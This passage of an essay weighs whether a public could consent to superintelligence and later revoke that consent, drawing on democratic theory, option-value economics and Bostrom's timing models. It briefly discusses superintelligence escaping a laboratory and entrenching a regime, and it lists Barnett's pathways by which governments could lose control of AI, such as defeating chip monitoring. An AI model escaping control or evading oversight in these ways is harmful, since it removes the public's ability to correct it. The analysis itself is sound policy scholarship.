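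Vobruba also criticizes the European Union for treating a vote against further integration as provisional and a vote in favor as final. He calls this "almost absurd", since people should most want to be able to reverse decisions of such historical weight. He recommends requiring more than a simple majority for such decisions and giving members a right to leave. The Union later adopted an exit clause, which Britain used.

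The *Statement on Superintelligence* has the same asymmetry, since the public could vote no any number of times, but a single yes would be final.

### Missiles, reactors and 51 percent

Vobruba took his question from a West German debate of the early 1980s. The political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe collected the debate in a 1984 volume whose title means "At the Limits of Majority Democracy". Their introduction, published in advance as the essay *Politik aus der Basis* (Guggenberger and Offe 1983), lists the decisions that had brought politics to a stalemate: nuclear power, new weapons, new media, chemicals in the environment, central data collection, airports and the clearance of whole urban districts.

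Residents around Wyhl, where the government planned a nuclear power station, feared it would turn their part of the Upper Rhine into another Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. Opponents of new nuclear missiles in Europe objected that the weapons would cut the warning time before an attack from about fifteen minutes to six. Habermas (1984), writing about civil disobedience, describes how protesters occupied the building site at Wyhl, rushed the sealed-off reactor site at Brokdorf and put up a village of huts on the site of a planned runway at Frankfurt airport.

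Guggenberger and Offe argue that majority rule works for ordinary conflicts, in which nobody stands to lose everything. Real incomes had risen for all groups since the 1870s, so people who lost a political fight could usually still expect to become better off. But rising incomes don't help a minority when a decision irreversibly damages what it regards as normal life. An election victory is a mandate limited in time and subject, they write, and nobody may "change the world" with 51 percent of the vote.

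They set a very low threshold for such damage. They see a great difference between taking for granted that a region will stay habitable and knowingly accepting a one-in-ten-million risk that it won't. The residents may well have felt that way, but as a rule this would forbid almost everything, since chemical plants and motorways also impose risks on people who voted against them. The test depends on what a minority considers normal, and a determined minority could call nearly anything normal.

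The journalist Theo Sommer warned that whoever dissolves the majority principle dissolves democracy. Guggenberger and Offe agree, but they blame the politicians who overstretch the principle by making decisions that impose risks on minorities far into the future, rather than the academics who point this out.

Events gave some support to Sommer. Parliament approved the missiles a few days before the essay came out, and West German democracy survived the protests. The decision also proved less final than it looked, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap the missiles. At Wyhl, the protesters won and the power station was never built. A minority can be wrong to think a decision is irreversible, and its own protests may be part of why the decision can be reversed. But the waste from the reactors that were built will be dangerous for thousands of years.

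### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the living

The people who will live with that waste had no vote on it. Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789, asking whether one generation has a right to bind another. He starts from a principle he considers self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" (*The Madison-Jefferson Exchange on the Ratification and the Bill of Rights*, Teaching American History). Usufruct is the right to use something without ruining it for the next holder. The historian Herbert Sloan writes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that Jefferson's principle was a commonplace at the time.

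Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He argued that a law older than that rests on the will of people who are no longer a majority of the living, so every law, public debt and constitution should expire after nineteen years.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations can repeal laws they dislike. He thought the power of repeal was no substitute for expiry, because people can't easily assemble, factions take over legislatures, and bribery corrupts them. When a law expires, its supporters have to find a majority to keep it, whereas repeal requires its opponents to find a majority to end it. This is a strong argument for giving any licence for superintelligence an end date, since the companies running it would probably be much better organized than the people who wanted it stopped.

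Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that if people failed to renew it in time, there would be no government at all. He also argued that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. Businesses and hospitals that relied on a superintelligence would face the same uncertainty in the last year of its licence.

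Madison's best-known reply, as the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarizes it, was that the improvements made by the dead form a debt on the living who benefit from them. He added that some public debts, such as the cost of fighting off an invader, are incurred largely for the sake of people not yet born. Supporters of superintelligence could similarly argue that if it ended most diseases, the next generation would benefit more than the voters who took the risk, and might owe something in return. But people can pay off a debt, and owing a benefactor something doesn't normally oblige them to let him run their affairs.

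Madison's most fundamental objection was that society depends on tacit assent. If silence never counted as agreement, each person who came of age would have to consent expressly to majority rule itself before any vote could bind them. Madison therefore thought we may presume that people accept a law when nobody objects to it.

According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, Madison thought Jefferson's ideas wildly impractical, and most commentators have agreed. Their disagreement is narrower when applied to superintelligence. Madison was defending laws that a living majority could repeal, and he presumed assent only until people objected. Under Jefferson's view, permission to operate a superintelligence would lapse unless the public renewed it, while under Madison's it would continue until the public cancelled it. Neither view would justify an operator continuing after the public had cancelled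 its permission.

### The mistake that democracy can't correct

Hitler used elections and an act of parliament to end German democracy in 1933. Three years later, the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh argued in his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam that a democracy may ban parties that want to abolish it. He reasoned that a later majority can correct any bad decision voters make except the decision to abolish democracy, because that decision also removes the means of correcting it.

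In *Militant Democracy* (2018), the legal philosopher Bastiaan Rijpkema understands democracy as self-correction, which requires regular elections, competition between parties and free speech. He argues that a democracy must tolerate a party whether it wants high taxes or no taxes, but may, as a last resort, ban a party that would take away the public's ability to change its mind.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen reached a similar principle through a different argument, which Lagerspetz reconstructs in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*. The argument is that a decision is legitimate only while a majority still supports it. We can find out whether a majority does only if people are free to challenge the decision, and a challenge is pointless if nobody can revoke it. On this view, a dictatorship can't be democratic even if a majority votes for it, because after the vote nobody can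 know whether the majority still wants it.

One common defence of the principle that decisions must be revocable is that people make mistakes. Lagerspetz points out that the principle might then be a mistake too, and it is hard to see why it alone should be permanent. Van den Bergh's version largely avoids this problem because it protects the ability to correct mistakes rather than any particular decision.

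Authorizing superintelligence would clearly resemble van den Bergh's exception if the system, or the few people who controlled it, became able to ignore elections, or if elections continued but the winners could no longer change anything important. It might also be harder to undo. Voting democracy away is not always final, since Spain, Portugal and Germany all became democracies again after dictatorships. Dictators die, and they need soldiers and officials who may stop obeying. A regime that ran its police and administration with superintelligence would need far fewer people, and its systems wouldn't grow old.

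The resemblance depends on assumptions that many people would reject. If operators could reliably shut the systems down when the public told them to, a later majority could revoke the authorization like any ordinary decision. The same would be true if the systems only did scientific research and people kept the power to decide how to use the results. Democracy might survive even a system that nobody could remove, provided the system was confined to one industry and voters still decided everything else.

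A party that promises to abolish elections will abolish them if it gets its way, whereas superintelligence might or might not. Van den Bergh's argument can't apply to every decision that carries some risk of ending democracy, because democracies keep armies that could stage a coup, and some keep nuclear weapons. Comparing the deployment of superintelligence to abolishing democracy seems far-fetched if the risk is one in a million, but fair if it is one in ten. The principle doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so two people who both accept it could vote in opposite ways because they disagree about the engineering, and therefore about how likely superintelligence is to end democracy.

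Refusal is not automatically safer, either. Someone who expects a hostile dictatorship to build superintelligence first could use van den Bergh's argument to support authorization, on the grounds that conquest would end democracy just as surely. This argument, like the warning that China would win, is much weaker if rivals refuse together.

A more optimistic opponent might say that elections are only a means of getting governments to do what people want, and that a well-designed superintelligence would do this better. Lagerspetz argues that people choosing a constitution without knowing their future place in society should rule out dictatorship, because a randomly chosen dictator has only a one-half chance of agreeing with any given person on a yes-or-no question, and majority rule does better. But this argument does not rule out a superintelligence that studied everyone's opinions and always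 did what the majority preferred, since it would satisfy people exactly as often as voting does.

A public could get what it wanted from a superintelligence and still lack control. Lagerspetz discusses the problem of the benevolent master, who orders his subjects to do only what they already want to do. If freedom only required rules to match people's wishes, these subjects would be free, but they don't seem to be. A natural answer is that the rules must match people's wishes *because* people helped make them. A public under a superintelligence that did what people wanted would have no remedy if the system stopped doing so.

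### Wars, dams and constitutions

Democracies have always made some decisions that no later majority could undo. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, gives war as the extreme case, because nobody can bring back the dead. Another example is building a dam that floods a valley. After Norwegians voted in 1905 to leave their union with Sweden, no later majority of Norwegians could have restored it without Sweden's agreement. Hardly anyone considers these decisions undemocratic for that reason.

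Andrae separates the power to repeal a rule from the power to undo its consequences, which is close to the distinction between legal revocation and restoration. He quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", which is roughly true of rules but plainly false of consequences. Some consequences, such as radioactive waste, are strictly irreversible. Others, which Andrae thinks are more common, are irreversible in practice because a society would prefer to go back but can't face the burden of doing so. His examples of these include changing the currency and moving from a planned economy to a market economy.

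Wars and dams limit what later majorities can choose but leave them with a working parliament, which seems to be why people tolerate such decisions. So the defensible principle is that a majority may make choices with permanent effects but may not take away the power to make further choices. This is narrower than a ban on irreversible decisions. It would permit a superintelligence that invented something nobody could uninvent, but not one that nobody could overrule on public questions.

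Politicians have bad reasons to favour irreversible decisions, so the fact that democracies often take such decisions doesn't justify taking them lightly. Andrae suggests that some politicians want to leave a monument to themselves. He also cites work by the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson on governments that limit what their successors can do, with Margaret Thatcher's reforms and Israeli settlement policy as examples. A government that favoured superintelligence and expected to lose the next election would have a similar motive to deploy it quickly.

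Constitutions are a different kind of counterexample, since they bind later majorities on purpose. Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids amendments to some of its principles. Andrae notes that several early American state constitutions declared certain provisions "forever inviolate". A supporter of superintelligence might ask why today's voters can't protect a licence the way founding generations protected these provisions.

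Unalterable constitutional clauses mostly protect the means of correcting decisions, including elections, free speech and the rights of the opposition. Lagerspetz argues that people who want to remain free have reason to make majority rule unalterable, because it gives them the best chance of getting their way later. An unalterable licence for superintelligence would use the same legal device to stop later majorities from getting their way.

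Other entrenched clauses have had less respectable purposes. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment lifting that restriction sooner. This is probably the nearest precedent for a constitutional guarantee that an industry could continue regardless of public opinion. Even that guarantee had an end date, and Congress banned the trade as soon as it could.

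### Should it take more than half?

Vobruba wants larger majorities for irreversible decisions, and many constitutions already require them for amendments. In *Die Mehrheitsregel*, a chapter in the West German volume, Bobbio (1984) points out that democracies don't make all their collective decisions by majority rule. Requiring two-thirds of voters to approve superintelligence would make it less likely that it was approved out of brief enthusiasm, and would leave fewer people on the losing side to persuade.

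Kelsen objected that a supermajority rule lets a minority govern. If a change needs 75% of the vote, just under 75% can want it and still not get it. A unanimity rule is worse, because one person can impose the existing situation on everyone else. Kelsen concluded that simple majority rule leaves the fewest people living under rules they oppose.

Lagerspetz supports this with a result proved by the political scientist Douglas Rae. Suppose five people vote yes or no on a proposal, and all 32 possible combinations of votes are equally likely. The bias appears when we count how often any one of them gets the outcome she voted for, counting the cases in which she votes yes separately from those in which she votes no.

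| Votes needed to approve | She votes yes and gets her way | She votes no and gets her way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 22 of 32 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 20 of 32 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 32 |

A simple majority treats both sides equally and gives the average voter the outcome she wants more often than any other threshold does. As the threshold rises, people who prefer the status quo win more often, but people who want change lose more than the others gain.

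But Rae's result assumes that every wrong outcome is equally bad. With three votes needed, a voter gets five unwanted approvals and five unwanted refusals. With four needed, she gets one unwanted approval and eleven unwanted refusals. The four-vote rule is better for her if an unwanted approval is more than one and a half times as bad as an unwanted refusal. If it is more than four times as bad, she should prefer unanimity. These numbers don't carry over to a country, where opinions aren't coin tosses, but the reasoning does. Requiring a supermajority is an unfair obstacle unless wrongly approving is much worse than wrongly refusing, in which case it is a sensible precaution.

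So the rule can't settle the dispute about superintelligence, because the two sides disagree about whether wrongly approving it or wrongly rejecting it would be worse. Someone who expects the technology to save millions of lives a year will think that a two-thirds requirement favours her opponents for no good reason. She might still accept the requirement if she could try again soon after losing a vote.

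A supermajority rule favors the existing situation, which changes once superintelligence is deployed. Before the vote to authorize it, a two-thirds rule protects people who want to keep the world without superintelligence. After deployment, the same rule would let just over a third of voters keep the systems running against the wishes of everyone else. If the reason for a high threshold is that approval is hard to undo, that reason applies to granting permission but not to withdrawing it. A law could therefore require two-thirds to authorize superintelligence and a simple majority to revoke the authorization, perhaps confirmed by a second vote some months later.

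The effect of a supermajority rule also depends on what the law allows by default. Where no law forbids superintelligence, companies may develop it without anyone's authorization. A two-thirds requirement for new AI laws would then protect the companies, because the public would need a supermajority to forbid development.

### Consent after deployment

Research on "democratic AI" has mostly looked for ways to let the public influence a system while developers are building it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this leaves out half of democracy. They write that consent of the governed has to continue for as long as a government stays in power, and that citizens must be able "to revoke consent". They conclude that the public needs a way to raise problems together after an AI system is in use.

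Under the proposed reporting system, people who use an AI system, or whom it affects, report bad experiences with it. An administrator, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator, combines the reports, looks for patterns, and acts if those patterns meet certain conditions. A developer might go back to an earlier version of its model, while an outside body might investigate, alert the press or gather evidence for a lawsuit.

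The model for this is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, but only analysis of many reports showed that the higher risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US database of complaints about banks, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned. The bank has to answer, but as far as the researchers know, the complaints taken together have never led to new enforcement or legislation.

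A reporting system like this would be useful for superintelligence, because a public can't sensibly withdraw its consent if it doesn't know what is going wrong. It would also help operators notice fading support. But reporting a problem is much weaker than revoking consent, because a report doesn't itself stop the system, and the argument moves rather quickly from one to the other. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that developers are not necessarily bound to fix the problems that reports reveal, and that a developer running its own reporting system could keep the findings to itself.

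An authorization could close part of that gap by giving the reports legal force. For example, a set number of confirmed reports of serious harm could trigger a public vote on whether to renew the licence, or could suspend the system until the vote. The public could then revoke the licence as well as complain, as long as somebody could still suspend the system.

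## Decision models of a refusal that can be revisited and an approval that cannot

We can estimate the value of being able to change a decision about superintelligence later, even though nobody can know in advance whether a public will regret authorizing it. Economists worked out the basic method in the 1970s, when they studied whether governments should allow building on wilderness.

### The value of choosing later

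Suppose a government can build on wild land this year or leave it alone. If it waits, it can still build next year, but if it builds, nobody can restore the wilderness. It doesn't yet know how much people will come to value the land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a government will build too readily if it compares only the expected benefits of building and preserving, because it ignores what it could learn by waiting. Henry (1974) published similar work in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

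The simple comparison leaves out the option value of waiting, called "quasi-option value" in the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. This value exists even for someone who cares only about the average outcome, but it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more.

The table applies this to superintelligence, using invented numbers for illustration. Refusing forever is worth 0, and delay reduces the payoff by 10 if the technology turns out to be good.

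| Choice | Good (probability 0.8) | Bad (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | +100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then approve | +90 | −300 | 12 |

A public that can wait and learn the truth does much better than one that approves now, because it gives up a little of the benefit and avoids the disaster entirely. Approving now is worth 20, which is still better than nothing. The option value is the 60-point difference between the bottom two rows, and all of it comes from learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information here is only 52, because a public that knew it would learn nothing would approve now and get 20 instead of waiting and getting 12.

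Now suppose the public can sometimes undo a bad approval. Let r be the probability that revocation works, and suppose that stopping the systems limits the loss to 30. Approving now is then worth 20 + 54r, which is 47 if revocation works half the time and about 69 if it works nine times out of ten. Both are less than the 72 that waiting is worth. Approving beats waiting only if r is above about 0.96.

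The result depends heavily on the loss from delay. If that loss is 40 instead of 10, waiting is worth only 48, and approval is the better choice once r exceeds about 0.52. If the loss is more than 75, the public should approve immediately even if it could never revoke the decision. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects a much larger loss from delay.

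The size of the disaster matters just as much. Someone who thinks a bad superintelligence would kill everyone might put the loss at 3,000 instead of 300, which would make approving now worth −520. They would probably also set r at zero, because nobody would be alive to revoke the approval.

### When waiting teaches little

The example assumes, very optimistically, that waiting reveals the whole truth. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is plausible for a wilderness, since a government can count its visitors. A public that refused superintelligence might learn a lot from research on weaker systems, or very little if the behavior it was worried about would appear only in superintelligence itself.

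A more modest assumption is that waiting exposes only some of the bad systems and never wrongly condemns a good one. The next table, also only an illustration, gives the share of bad systems that waiting would have to expose to be better than approving now. It assumes that revocation works equally well no matter when the public approves.

| Probability that revocation works | If delay costs 10 | If delay costs 40 |
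|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 70% | Waiting is never better |

If nobody could switch the systems off and people would lose little by delaying, waiting would be worthwhile even if it exposed only one bad system in seven. But if people could fairly reliably revoke their approval and would lose a lot by delaying, even perfect information wouldn't be worth waiting for.

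*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) describes earlier work by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on reforms whose effects people can learn only by trying them. If voters reject such a reform, they have no new evidence at the next vote and reject it again. When the reform is reversible, the obvious solution is to try it and repeal it if it fails, but that isn't possible with a superintelligence that nobody can remove.

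A possible compromise is to build the system without deploying it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the real system in a restricted setting. This faster progress might last weeks or months before slowing. If he is right, the prohibition on development that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands would prevent people from getting the information they most need.

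That is a serious drawback, but the compromise relies on the system staying in the laboratory. Someone could steal its weights, or it could escape. Building it would then be the irreversible step, so the public would need to vote before construction, when people would know less.

The original result is also less general than the example suggests, because it concerns a choice between building and not building. Hanemann (1989) notes that some conclusions change when a developer can choose how much to build. This matters for superintelligence because a licence could cover anything from one laboratory to the whole economy. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

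### Voting until the answer is yes

Being able to vote again after a refusal can work against caution if an approval is final. Suppose a country votes on superintelligence every year, and each vote has a 10% chance of approving it. The probability of at least one yes in 20 years is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the first yes is permanent, the country would have superintelligence for an average of about 12 of those years, compared with two if each result applied for only one year.

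Governments have repeated votes in real life. The political theorists Niesen and Patberg mention Ireland, which rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in a 2008 referendum and held another in 2009.

A simple remedy is to require two yes votes in a row, which cuts the probability of approval over 20 years from 88% to about 16%. After the Brexit referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff similarly suggested that leaving should have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons (quoted in Moldovanu and Rosar 2019, an earlier version of *Brexit*). Rose, in *Voting once or voting twice*, also recommends a second referendum when the first approves only a principle, so that people can change their minds once they have seen the detailed plan. For superintelligence, the second vote could come after the test results.

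These percentages assume that each vote is independent of the last, which is clearly wrong, since most of the voters are the same people with the same opinions. At the other extreme, if opinions never changed and there was a 10% chance that the public favored superintelligence, the probability of approval would be 10% under either rule, however many votes the public held.

Something in between is more realistic. Suppose the long-run chance of a yes is still 10%, but a yes in one year raises the chance of a yes in the next to 50%. The probability of at least one yes in 20 years falls to about 70%, while the probability of two in a row rises to about 42%. A second vote is therefore a weaker safeguard if it comes before the public mood has changed, which is a good reason to space the votes out. But support that lasts through two well-spaced votes may be the considered opinion that the rule was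 meant to find.

Moldovanu and Rosar's model also allows for voters thinking about what other voters will do. In each period, leaving is worth 1 to the people it currently suits and 0 to everyone else, while remaining is worth one half to everybody. If people could reverse either choice, a simple majority would give the best result. When leaving is permanent, society should leave only if support exceeds one half plus the option value of remaining. For example, if support is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and people value next year 90% as much as this one, the threshold is about 76%.

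This argument for a supermajority differs from the claim that a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal. In the example, leaving and remaining are equally good on average, and the threshold is higher entirely because only one of them is permanent. So even someone optimistic about superintelligence has some reason to accept a threshold above a simple majority, if she agrees that nobody could undo the approval.

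Voters in the model can also make a self-fulfilling mistake. A voter who expects others to approve leaving soon anyway sees little point in holding out, so she votes for whatever benefits her now. If enough voters reason this way, the vote to leave passes even though they would all prefer never to leave. The same could plausibly happen with superintelligence, since many people already think it is inevitable. Moldovanu and Rosar find that a large enough supermajority requirement prevents this outcome, and that setting the requirement too low can do much more damage than setting it too high.

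They also consider a rule under which either side wins permanently if its margin is large enough, and otherwise everyone votes again. It works well in the model, partly because a yes seems less inevitable when a final no is possible. But a final no would take away the main advantage of refusing superintelligence, which is that the public can approve it later if the evidence improves. Requiring two yes votes keeps that option, although the 2019 paper finds that it can cause unnecessary delay when leaving is the right decision.

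### One yes among many countries

Several governments deciding separately create much the same problem as one government deciding repeatedly. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action alone. Each person independently estimates whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, and each person has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for yearly votes. In one of their examples, p is about 16%, and with four people it is slightly more likely than not that someone acts.

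They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it.

If five countries each had a 2% chance per year of authorizing superintelligence, and their decisions were independent, the probability that at least one would do so within 20 years would be about 87%. In practice they would share evidence and watch one another, so the real figure could be quite different. One country's approval seems more likely to make the others hurry than to frighten them into refusing.

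Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a result requires everyone's cooperation and any one party can block it, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. Shutting down superintelligence worldwide could have the same structure. Although one government might be enough to start superintelligence, stopping it would require all of them, because any country that kept its systems running would prevent effective revocation.

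Their preferred remedies include a majority vote among those able to act, with everyone agreeing to follow the result. But they acknowledge that such a vote could leave out millions of people who would be affected but can't act themselves, and it doesn't help if one country intends to go ahead regardless.

Bostrom and colleagues also take seriously the objection that much of history's progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this record to cast doubt on the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Another reply is that a society can usually recover from a dissident who turns out to be wrong, but might not recover from a mistaken deployment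 of superintelligence. The objection is stronger the more recoverable such a deployment would be.

### People who die during the wait

The worked example's delay cost of 10 may be far too low. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but is also in danger without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

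He starts with a deliberately simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore increase average life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone were below about 97%.

That threshold is correct given the assumptions, but hardly anyone would accept the gamble. At a 97% risk, the average combines a small chance of living for more than a thousand years with a very large chance of dying now. Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, which makes waiting more attractive but does not change his general conclusion.

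His more useful model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the present risk of catastrophe, k is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Suppose the present risk is 20%, as in the worked example. The formula gives a best delay of about eight months if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, about two and a half years if it cuts the risk by half each year, and a little over one year if it cuts the risk by 90% each year. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best, because people would die while waiting for very little improvement. The delays are longer when the initial risk is higher. For example, with a 50% risk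 that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years.

These waits are much shorter than many supporters of a prohibition would like. They are also only partly comparable with the worked example, because in this version researchers make the system safer by a predictable amount but never find out whether it is one of the good ones. When Bostrom includes safety tests, launching early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing becomes better than fixing a date in advance. He notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which is essentially the argument for option value again.

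The models' biggest limitation for the question of consent is how they define success. A failed launch kills everyone, so no public remains to withdraw consent. If the launch succeeds, people live for a very long time, and Bostrom adjusts for their quality of life. A world in which everyone was healthy at 900 but could never remove the system that governed them would count as a success, unless somebody decided that losing self-government made those lives much worse. The models also include only people who are alive today. Bostrom says that extinction risk becomes a central concern if future generations count too, and leaves that analysis for later work.

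He acknowledges that the best date differs between people. Old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait longer. Those with more to gain wouldn't necessarily vote for one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, gives his age as 58 and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Many old people would presumably also put their grandchildren's safety before their own chance of a cure.

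Even so, people who die during the wait can't benefit from a later approval, so for them the refusal is irreversible. If enough people die this way, the loss from delay is closer to 40 than to 10, and a fairly reliable way of revoking a bad approval could be enough to justify going ahead.

### Refusals that close options

A refusal can also become irreversible for everyone else if a rival builds superintelligence first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants companies to slow down.

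Suppose, in the worked example, that waiting gives a rival some chance of building superintelligence first, and that approving now would prevent this but could not be revoked. If the rival is first, the public gets none of the benefits but suffers the full loss if the system is bad. Waiting is still better as long as the rival's chance of being first is below about 39%. The limit falls to about 25% if living under a rival's working superintelligence would harm the public as much as a good one of its own would benefit it.

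People who take the rival seriously may thus be right to reject waiting unilaterally. But approving now might not prevent the rival from building superintelligence, and could make it hurry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume development only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan is meant to keep both options open, although it would use up some of America's lead if the talks failed.

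Even without a rival, a public might be unable to reverse a refusal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that precautions can cause irreversible losses, and the OECD guidance also notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, may be irreversible. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could harden into a "permaban". Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide that it was still too soon. Campaigning might also make the idea of superintelligence disreputable, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue.

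He also thinks that a badly designed pause could make the eventual launch more dangerous, so a public that waited might be approving a riskier launch than the one it could approve today. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when it ended. In the worst case, people could build superintelligence on ordinary computers and no government could control it.

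Suppose the public waits and learns that superintelligence is safe, but has only some chance of then approving it. In the worked example, if a bad approval is irrevocable, waiting is still better as long as that chance is above about 28%. If revocation works half the time, the chance has to be above about 65%. So we need to know how often publics have reversed a refusal, as well as how hard it is to reverse an approval.

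### What a real delay was estimated to buy

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily delay pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and the security around its model weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

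Anthropic had postponed one training run but continued its other research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, came to a much smaller figure for the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that its model gave a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Waiting before using a new AI model for research would have a larger effect. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The group's most effective proposal of this kind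 is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year.

All of these figures come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland says his estimates for the waiting periods are highly uncertain. But the figures suggest that a public could vote to wait and get very little delay if the law stopped only one activity.

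If Anthropic got six weeks of extra security work and the benefits of AI arrived only two or three days later, the delay did little harm by Bostrom's standards and was not necessarily a failure. The forecast doesn't cover how much the company learned in those six weeks, or whether it would have cancelled the training run if it had learned something bad.

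## Engineering analyses of what could be switched off, recalled or forgotten

The case for waiting is much weaker if people could reliably stop a superintelligence they had come to regret. Nobody can test that yet, because no superintelligence exists. But one would presumably need chips, a file of weights, and people who knew how to build it. So we can ask whether a government could switch off the chips and recall the weights, and whether people might eventually forget how to make another one.

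*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is the most detailed recent analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a halt, and he co-wrote a 2025 proposal for a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. His judgments about what is hopeless therefore deserve some caution, but the paper's most important facts, such as the size of a model's weights, do not depend on his politics.

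Barnett mostly considers whether governments could stop AI development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model. A public that had authorized superintelligence and then changed its mind would be in a worse position, because the model would already be running.

### A plan for restraint and how it could fail

Under Barnett's plan, governments would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the limit, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Each country would let the others check its compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous.

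His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A superintelligence would almost certainly qualify, since it would be better than any human at cognitive tasks, including AI research.

He then describes fifteen "pathways" by which governments could lose the ability to carry out this plan, in four groups:

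- Governments lose control of the hardware, because they can't find the chips or can't trust the monitoring.
- The limit on training stops working, because people learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips or across many small sites.
- Somebody develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically difficult, for example because society depends on AI or rival countries refuse inspections.

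The table gives the main pathways and Barnett's rating of how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Pathway | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments can't track new chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Training limit | Developers can train across many small sites | Difficult |
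| Training limit | Better methods keep reducing the computing needed | Almost impossible |
| Training limit | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
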